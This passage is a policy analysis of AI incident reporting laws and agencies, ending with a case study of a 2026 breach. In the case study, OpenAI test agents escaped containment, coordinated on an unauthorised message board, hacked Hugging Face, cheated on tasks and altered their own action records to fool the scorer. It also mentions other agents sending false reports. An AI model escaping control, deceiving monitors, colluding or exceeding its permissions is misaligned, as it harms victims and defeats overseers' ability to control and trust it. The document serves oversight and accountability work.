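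The state can fine an employer that retaliates against a whistleblower up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. Whistleblowers can also sue, but it is unclear what they could win. Greenberg Traurig says they may seek damages for any harm they suffered, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages.

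Embedded evaluators create a new problem because SB 53 doesn't list them among the people to whom employees can safely disclose information. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, employees who read about the case may be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, but a legal protection would be harder to withdraw than a company's encouragement. Newsom's experts recommend extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and it could usefully cover conversations with approved evaluators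 too.

### Reports from victims, users and government testers

Victims, users and researchers do not need a developer's permission to report what they saw, so they are especially useful for finding incidents that a developer has not reported. If a payroll company tells the state about a strange login from a particular network address, and the developer renting that network has reported nothing, an official knows to ask that developer about it.

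California's emergency office must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. The state presumably wanted to avoid investigating every complaint about a chatbot. It could still require a review when an organisation reports that somebody entered its computers and provides its access records.

Victims and users see only part of an AI incident, and few organisations collect their reports. In 2024 CSET cited a survey that found only two active collections of AI incidents based on reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

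Government testers can examine a model directly instead of relying on its developer's account. They can repeat a developer's test to see whether they get the same result, which makes them a good check on false claims about what a model can do. They are less likely to discover an incident inside the company, because they don't read the company's logs. They also have far less money than the companies. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

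### The choices facing California

The Carnegie report calls SB 53's approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify what the companies claim. The report argues that early decisions about carrying out the law will affect for years how California manages frontier AI risks. These decisions include how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents.

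How specific a framework is determines what an auditor can check. If a developer commits to 500 hours of biology testing by at least three virologists, an auditor can count the hours and read the virologists' CVs, whereas almost any amount of testing would satisfy a commitment to "appropriate" testing. Sorting incoming reports matters because somebody has to read a victim's report and compare it with developers' filings to discover that a developer failed to report the incident.

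The Carnegie report also concludes that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's experts want the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also want developers to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

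Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this was law when the legislature prepared to return on December 7. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting. Legislators should set the baseline standards before they make audits compulsory, or at least at the same time. Otherwise auditors will spend their first years checking companies against frameworks the companies wrote themselves.

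## Who receives reports and what protects the sender

California's developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which deals mostly with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. An engineer explaining how an agent got past a gateway may wonder whether anyone there will understand her, and her company's lawyers will want to know who else might read the report. Either concern, if strong enough, will make the report short and vague.

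Kolt and colleagues argue that a government recipient needs four qualities:

- Information security: it can protect very sensitive information from theft and misuse.
- Technical competence: its staff can understand a report and draw conclusions from it.
- Governance capacity: it has the resources and legal authority to respond.
- Independence: it has reasons to respond consistently and impartially.

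An agency that leaks reports could give attackers a list of unpatched flaws. An agency without experts or legal powers will do little with a good report, and one that wants to protect a company it favours may deliberately do nothing. Kolt and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments would need a lot of time and talent to build agencies with the necessary security, expertise, legal powers and impartiality. They suggested that cyber and biological information might go to agencies that specialise in those fields.

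### How the recipients compare

National Law Review reports that, under the US government's October 2026 guidance, developers should first meet their legal duties, including reporting cyber incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily report AI-specific incidents and near misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests models, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

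| Recipient | Information security | Technical competence | Power to act | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Must limit internal-use reports to staff who need them | Cyber specialists, little record with AI models | Weak | The governor appoints its director |
| EU AI Office | Legal duty of confidentiality | Specialist staff, but few for the task | Strong | Part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI |
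| CAISSI | Less practised with secrets than the NSA | Strong on testing models | None over companies | Part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry |
| NSA | Probably the strongest | Strong on cyberattacks | Little over private developers | Part of the Department of War, which buys AI |
| CISA | Experienced, but intruders have breached it | Strong on cyberattacks | Limited | Part of the Department of Homeland Security |
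| Super Intelligence Force | Led by the director of national intelligence | Borrows from other agencies | Can coordinate prosecutors and regulators | Answers to the president |

The EU AI Office is in the best position to act, because the Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. California's office can do little more than send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, which SB 53 allows after the office has considered the risks to trade secrets and security.

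Even a cybersecurity agency can fail to protect information. In January 2024, intruders got into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans, though the agency found no evidence that they had copied any.

Staffing matters as much as legal power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made this point about a proposed US framework in which federal evaluators would test models before release. Developers could release a model if the evaluators missed their deadline, so the requirement would work only if the agency had the capacity to finish tests on time. Incident reporting has the same weakness if reports wait three months for a qualified reader.

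None of these bodies has all four qualities. Companies hesitate to share information with an agency that can punish them, and according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, agencies without enforcement powers tend to earn more trust. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports, because a long list of accidents makes them look bad. Few systems in other industries try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, since the two aims call for different designs.

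A government could therefore have a regulator receive mandatory reports of serious incidents and a technical body such as CAISSI collect and study voluntary reports. This works only if companies know in advance when the technical body will pass a report to the regulator.

### Giving each recipient only what it needs

Under Kolt and colleagues' "differential disclosure," a developer gives each recipient a different version of the information. The developer could withhold development details from rivals and outside experts, and share some details with only one part of the government.

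Cybersecurity agencies already label documents to show how widely they may be shared. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) carries the label TLP:CLEAR, so recipients may share it freely. The most restrictive label, TLP:RED, limits information to its individual recipients.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that looks for flaws in software. The agent discovers an unknown flaw in a remote-access program, uses it to leave the test network and logs into a water company's office computers. It reads some maintenance schedules and stops. Investigators find that training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any means. The program's maker has not yet fixed the flaw.

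| Detail | Government | Rival developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | The full action log | The route in outline and the safeguards that failed | An agent entered a utility's office computers during a test |
| The software flaw | Everything, to the cybersecurity agency only | Advice to keep remote-access programs off test networks | A full description once a fix is available |
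| The victim | The water company's name | "A utility" | "A utility", unless the company agrees to more |
| The training | Exact rewards, data and computing power | Training rewarded finished tasks by any route | The same, in one sentence |
| The developer | Its name | No name | Its name, unless officials have good reason to withhold it |

The developer would also have to tell the program's maker about the flaw, and the water company about everything the agent read.

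The row about training is the hardest to get right. If the developer withheld everything about its training methods, as Kolt and colleagues propose, a rival would tighten its network controls but keep rewarding its own agents in the same way. A sentence describing the kind of mistake would be enough for the rival to check its own training without knowing the exact rewards, and would reveal little of commercial value.

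Splitting information within government also makes patterns harder to spot. If the cybersecurity agency hears only about flaws and CAISSI hears only about training, nobody will notice that three agents trained in the same way have broken out of containment. At least one office should receive both kinds of report.

Information hazards, meaning facts that could help someone cause harm, are the best reason for these restrictions. For example, emailing the details of an unpatched flaw to eight agencies creates eight more places where they could be stolen. Kolt and colleagues worry that attackers could intercept a report or that an intended recipient could misuse it. They want developers to send reports as securely as they store their own secrets.

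Kolt and colleagues want the outside experts who see these reports to have strong information security, knowledge of a field such as virology, and a habit of considering how someone might exploit a system. The experts would also advise governments on what developers should report, which could help an agency whose staff lack that knowledge.

### Reciprocity and anonymity

Under Kolt and colleagues' principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information receive any from the others. Suppose there are six companies, each company's lessons are worth $3 million to each of the others, and sharing its own lessons costs a company $5 million in lost advantage. If the other five share with everyone, a company gains $15 million whether or not it shares, so it saves $5 million by withholding its lessons. Under reciprocity, a company that withholds its lessons gains nothing, so it does better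 by sharing them for a net gain of $10 million.

Under the same figures, joining early loses money. If only one other company has joined, the next to join gains $3 million and loses $5 million. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers commit together in advance and pay a deposit, which they get back gradually as they take part in good faith. The deposit makes it expensive to sign up and then contribute nothing.

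Reciprocity is a bad rule for urgent warnings, though. A start-up with nothing to contribute may be about to connect the same remote-access program to its own test network. Governments should send urgent warnings to every developer and require reciprocity only for detailed lessons.

Removing a developer's name from a report protects the developer's reputation, but there are so few frontier developers that readers can often guess who sent it. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five, and mentioning a test that only one of them uses would identify the sender. Kolt and colleagues accept that anonymity will sometimes fail. They would anonymize reports to rivals and experts but give governments the names, which officials need to ask further questions.

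### Why companies hesitate

Trade secrets are the easiest concern to address. A report about an unreleased model can reveal what a company will sell next year, but rivals can learn from the incident without seeing those details.

Reputation is harder to protect, because a company that reports an incident attracts criticism it could have avoided by keeping quiet. After Anthropic disclosed in October that its model had submitted visa forms and sent a false police tip, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, Jay Clayton, demanded immediate and full openness towards everyone affected, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

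Companies also suspect that their rivals aren't reporting. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes that four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and puts the likely total at over 80. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap, but a company that believes the higher figure has less reason to volunteer its own cases. A mandatory rule helps because companies can then expect their rivals to report too.

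Senders probably worry most about lawsuits, and Hoefer warns that candid reports could help plaintiffs. In a survey of healthcare providers by Harper and Helmreich (2005), 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites this survey and a finding by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) that companies that fear lawsuits may even deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less to work from.

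The White House has given companies mixed signals about how it will treat what they report. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" exchange with them, according to MeriTalk, but he also said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His vice chair, Scott Kupor, plans to coordinate with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports. Both aims are reasonable, but a company's lawyers will advise it to write very carefully to an office that works with prosecutors unless the government explains how prosecutors may use the company's reports.

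### Exemptions from public-records laws

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or a rival can't get one by asking the state. This addresses concerns about trade secrets and some of the worry about reputation, but not about lawsuits, since a court can still order the company to hand over its own copy.

Federal protection can go further. CISA can shield voluntary reports from disclosure under its Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The law behind the programme also stops people from using protected information directly in civil lawsuits if the company submitted it in good faith. The programme covers information about critical infrastructure, so a report on the break-in at the water company would probably qualify, but a report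 on an agent that misbehaved only inside its developer's test network might not.

The October guidance doesn't address legal privilege, the right to keep some communications with lawyers secret. An article in National Law Review by lawyers who advise companies recommends conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate to preserve that right. A company that follows this advice may write a thorough account of an incident but never share it with other developers.

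### Aviation's safe harbour

The usual model for a safe harbour is America's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace can report the mistake to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lesson. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it generally waives the penalty if the pilot reported within 10 days and the mistake was not deliberate. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

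*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* attributes the success of the US aviation reporting system to several features. NASA, which receives the reports, doesn't regulate pilots, and the FAA mostly can't use the reports to punish them. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design, and reporters regularly hear what NASA has learned from their reports. The railway version also involved NASA but was unsuccessful, and some companies left because they thought it was ineffective.

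Much of this would be hard to copy for AI. Anonymity works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it fails among five companies, so an AI safe harbour would have to rely on legal limits on how officials and courts use a report. It would also protect corporations that profit from taking risks, whereas the aviation system mainly protects individuals who made a mistake at work. The FAA built its programme on a close relationship with the airlines, and a similar relationship with AI companies could lead a regulator to put the companies' interests ahead of the public's.

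GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how AI companies would respond. It could run for two years and cover only near misses and minor break-ins. The best test of the pilot might be whether independent investigators later found the protected reports more complete than the unprotected ones. The number of reports would be a weaker measure, since it might also rise because companies had improved their monitoring or used more agents.

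### Does protection shield negligence?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can reward carelessness. Suppose an engineer warned in January that the developer's test network wasn't secure, her manager ignored her, and the agent broke into the water company in March. If filing a report removed the developer's liability, the developer would face no penalty for ignoring her. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour.

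Suppose an AI agent does $20 million of damage to a victim who has a 1 in 5 chance of finding out which company was responsible. Keeping quiet would cost the company $4 million on average, while reporting would cost it the full $20 million. A safe harbour that capped damages at $3 million would make reporting cheaper than keeping quiet, but the victim would bear the other $17 million.

A penalty for concealment would leave the victim's claim intact. The penalty would have to be $80 million for concealment to cost the company as much, on average, as reporting, because the company would then face a 1 in 5 chance of losing $100 million (the penalty plus the $20 million claim). If outside checks raised the chance of discovery to 1 in 2, a $20 million penalty would be enough. So the better the outside checks, the less a government needs to offer companies in exchange for reporting.

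A law can also protect a report without shielding the other evidence of what happened, as the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) does for cyberattacks. Nobody can demand the report in a lawsuit or use it as evidence, but logs, emails and other records that the company didn't create for the report remain available. The engineer's January warning would still be available to the court, and the developer couldn't make its position worse by describing the break-in candidly to the government.

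This is the best starting point for an AI safe harbour. A government could also reduce penalties for companies that report early, and withdraw the reduction if a company left out facts, ignored a known fault or failed to make repairs. Victims should keep their right to compensation in every case, since they had no say in the risk.

### What happens to a report afterwards

A report prevents harm only if someone works out the cause, changes something and checks that the change helped. Other industries have mature methods for each step, but AI researchers haven't yet agreed on how to classify or investigate incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

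The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel between companies, under its members' 2025 sharing agreement. Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or planning a response to an incident. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which can make rivals wary of exchanging information.

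The Forum reported in May 2026 that the first year had produced concrete improvements in members' safety and security. Outsiders have little way of confirming this, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how members carry out and use the agreement. The pilot covers only six companies, which do not include xAI or the Chinese developers. The Forum wants to add more companies and is considering how to share information with governments.

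California's yearly anonymised summaries, due from January 2027, must combine developers' reports and leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets or security. But very few events meet the state's reporting threshold. If developers report only one incident in a year, the summary will either identify the company or contain almost no information. California, New York and Illinois could reduce this problem by publishing a joint summary, since their definitions are nearly the same.

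GovAI wants regulators to make sure that lessons reach the whole industry. The EU's rules don't require developers to share them routinely. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board offers a model for sharing lessons and following up on repairs. It investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, and companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to information. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to any recommendation the board makes to it. An AI investigator could publish its recommendations in the same way and require each developer to answer, so the public could see who had refused.

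### The White House's demand for disclosure

In October, the Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. According to RMF24, it called this a critical national security duty, said it would not tolerate late reports, and told companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Axios account of the demand specified no sanctions or way to monitor compliance.

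The statement is not a law, so a company probably could not be fined just for ignoring it. Companies still have strong practical reasons to comply, since the same government buys their products and has suspended a model before. But it is hard to report "immediately" without knowing what counts as an incident, when the duty begins and which office to call.

Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is designing the process that should answer these questions. The task force has 120 days from October 4, or until about February 1, 2027, to make its recommendations to the president. According to MeriTalk, Kupor has also suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the power to verify compliance.

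### The October guidance

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16 are voluntary but much more specific. The agencies define an AI control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They define a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of such an incident. Both definitions are far broader than California's.

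Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including organisations it only passed through to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. Reports to CAISSI and the NSA should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because an ordinary cyber report would cover only which computers the agent entered. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want developers to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

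An executive at Mitiga, a security company with a commercial interest in victims' defences, criticises the guidance for leaving out victims. About half the incidents that developers disclosed reached an outside party, and none of those victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance wasn't written for them. The criticism is fair about the lack of advice for victims, because a payroll company won't learn from the guidance how to spot an agent in its network. But developers who follow it would warn victims, and they should also set up a way for victims to contact them.

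The practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, according to National Law Review. If so, courts could be less sympathetic to a company that ignored them, even though no regulator can enforce them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) outlines the agency's plans for further work on sharing information about incidents. The road map has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. Participants in the May workshop behind it noted that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain sensitive information.

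### Britain and Australia

British policymakers have discussed a central recipient for some time. In 2024, Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents. The department might start with a pilot database for the most urgent gap and eventually collect reports from all UK regulators. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to AI regulation in *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026, though its recommendations don't bind the government.

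Australia has been considering mandatory reporting since an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal. That case shows why a national law needs to name who receives reports. The victim, the agency that runs Medicare, is part of the government but has no particular reason to know which other organisations an AI agent might have entered, or whom to warn.

### Overlapping rules and a common form

Suppose the agent at the water company had also injured someone. Its developer might have to report the incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU AI Office, and the federal government would want it to tell CISA, CAISSI, the NSA and the Super Intelligence Force. If each of the eight received an initial report, an update and a final report, the developer would have to produce 24 documents, and the engineers who can explain the incident would also have to contain it.

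*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements at 22 US federal agencies. Some of these requirements duplicate each other, which makes more work for companies, and officials learn less because the resulting data is hard to combine. In a study of cloud computing, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) warned that differing national requirements may also give companies an incentive to find reasons not to report.

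Reducing the overlap is slow. CISA proposed its rule under CIRCIA in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. On October 1, 2026, it sent a final version to the White House, which was still reviewing it on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*. Many comments on the proposal asked for less paperwork and a better fit with other federal rules.

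A common reporting form would be easier to agree on than a common law. CISA's revised form for cyberattacks, launched in November, uses standard terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so analysts can compare reports and notice when attacks on different organisations are connected. CISA estimates that a report takes about 30 minutes, including gathering the information, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026).

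AI developers couldn't use that form as it stands, because its main categories are malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats. The water company could tick "hacking" and describe the break-in well, but those categories don't cover what the developer had told its agent to do or how the agent's training contributed. A form for AI incidents would also need standard terms for those facts.

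Governments could agree on a shared core of perhaps a dozen questions and let each regime add its own. A developer would answer the shared questions once and send the answers to every office that required them. A single point of contact could reduce the work further. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes one report of a chemical spill or a railway accident and passes it to the agencies responsible.

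A single office would also hold reports of every developer's worst incidents in one place, making it a very attractive target for spies. It could limit the danger by forwarding the details of unpatched flaws to the cybersecurity agency and keeping only a reference number. Putting the same number on every copy of a report would let officials in Sacramento and Brussels recognize that they were reading about the same incident, even if they had received different versions.

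## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the rules

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is the best-documented case for testing these rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when its agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to.

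### From the first alerts to the August reports

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. In late May, according to its technical report of August 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team said there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. It took the system offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

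| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the attack and cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate new activity inside its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
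| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's live dataset service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services.

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection only by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach.

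The outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with Redwood Research.

### Why California required no report

OpenAI is a large frontier developer under SB 53, and both models involved probably exceeded the law's compute threshold, so the dispute in California was about whether the breach itself had to be reported. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the breach didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

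The agents clearly escaped OpenAI's control, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The known damage is also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

This explanation is based on the statute. GovAI's summary of the officials' position doesn't give their reasons, so they may have reasoned differently.

They must also have decided that the deception clause didn't apply, which is a closer call. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July, when much less was public. They thought the agents might have used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that they had. Agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful alterations. However, the agents were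 trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and a company lawyer could argue that a scorer isn't part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

The exception for tests designed to bring out deception probably doesn't help OpenAI, since this test was meant to measure hacking. The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, because nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited. The opposite view is also reasonable, because hundreds of agents attacked a company together without instructions, and a more damaging attack of the same kind could be catastrophic. The officials' conclusion is defensible, but the August findings make it less obvious than it looked in July.

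Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or how much the risk has grown, until someone investigates. A law that makes the report depend on those answers puts the investigation before the report, when the report should come first.

The New York and Illinois laws, which use the same definition, would not have required a report even if they had been in force.

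The federal AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would not cover the breach, even though they cited it. The bill would require reports of several kinds of event, including a loss of control or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The breach happened during a structured test. This mismatch is probably because the draft is dated July 13, before anyone had announced the breach. Moran's earlier AI Incident Reporting Act fits the breach better because it lists attempts by a model to gain unauthorised access.

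### Whether the EU AI Act covered it

Writing for the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the breach was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's text supports the first claim if each of these steps holds:

1. OpenAI provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, almost certainly qualifies.
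2. The duty applies even though the breach began in an internal test. METR had already counted GPT-5.6 Sol among public models in June, so the Act's exemption for research before a model reaches the market shouldn't cover it.
3. The breach directly or indirectly led to a harm on the Act's list. "Serious harm to property" is the likeliest candidate.
4. OpenAI therefore had to tell the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", the words of Article 55 that act legal quotes.

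The step about internal testing depends on OpenAI having happened to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, alongside the other model, an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to the prototype. Only 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set METR studied, which came from agents that used the attackers' message board, were from GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had tested the prototype alone, it could have argued that no model on the market was involved and that the Act didn't apply.

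It is also uncertain whether the breach caused the kind of harm that the Act's definition covers. Hugging Face lost control of private code and had to repair its systems, but it still has the code. If the agents read personal data, the breach might count as a violation of fundamental rights, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice in 2025. The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which implies that such a breach can be a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch's first claim is therefore plausible, but the Code supports it better than the Act's own definition does.

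What OpenAI did next supports their warning about future incidents. In September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compared that episode with the Act's four kinds of harm and found no obvious match. Hennis, who writes for a training company, suggests that OpenAI reported anyway partly because, under the Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

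A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an event must be before a company has to report it. A company may have good reasons for reporting a wiki takeover and not a security incident, but outsiders can't predict from the law which events it will report.

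The Commission also had little power over OpenAI in July. It began enforcing the Act on August 2, about three weeks after the breach, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The new public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A separate channel takes complaints about those duties from companies that build on the provider's model. A victim that uses none of OpenAI's models would therefore need another way to tell the Commission about a missing report.

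### What each deadline would have required

The Code's reporting period starts when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and July 20 is the best estimate of that date. The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own network, and the company says that it had no evidence then linking the alert to Hugging Face.

OpenAI seems to have notified the Commission almost immediately. On July 31, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials gave no date, but OpenAI found the link on July 20 and announced it on July 21, so the notice probably came on one of those days. It is less clear whether this was a formal incident report, because one official said the Commission would see whether it needed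 to "follow up more formally".

The deadlines would have fallen on these dates if each rule had applied:

| Deadline | Counted from the start of the break-in, July 11 | Counted from the evidence of July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | July 14 | July 23 |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breaches) | July 16 | July 25 |
| 7 days (Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act) | July 18 | July 27 |
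| 15 days (California) | July 26 | August 4 |

A notice on July 21 would have met every deadline in the last column. None of these rules would have shortened the delay that mattered, which was the nine days OpenAI took to find out what its agents had done. If Hugging Face hadn't caught the agents on July 13, they would have had another week inside its systems before OpenAI noticed.

A duty to report near misses would have started the reporting period much earlier if it had covered the agents' takeover of an internal system. Counting from July 5, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A seven-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the agents were already inside.

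An official would have needed to read that report and act on it within three days, which is a lot to expect. OpenAI already had the same facts and still resumed testing. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how much the agents were communicating with each other. The report would more likely have helped because somebody would have had to write down what the agents had done and send it to those leaders for approval. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

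Hennis points out that the Code already requires a developer to take near misses into account when it identifies risks, and that a near miss can require it to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report. But the developer doesn't have to report a near miss when it happens, so the AI Office had no reason to expect a report on July 5.

### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The team received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

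OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they worked together to find ways to cheat. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

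These numbers are probably close to right. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that their data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They are less sure about the agents' reasoning. The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in six days, so the team delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They checked what they could, caught several errors and expect that others remain. They found no case of the model misleading them, but couldn't rule it out.

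The scope was a bigger limit. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators didn't assess how well the safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. METR thinks a full investigation should trace the behaviour back to training and test the planned fixes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

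OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

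Even with these limits, the public learned far more than the state would have learned from California's form. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders couldn't answer, such as how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI's August report answers both. No American law required OpenAI to publish those answers, and another company could withhold the same information.

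### Where the accounts differ

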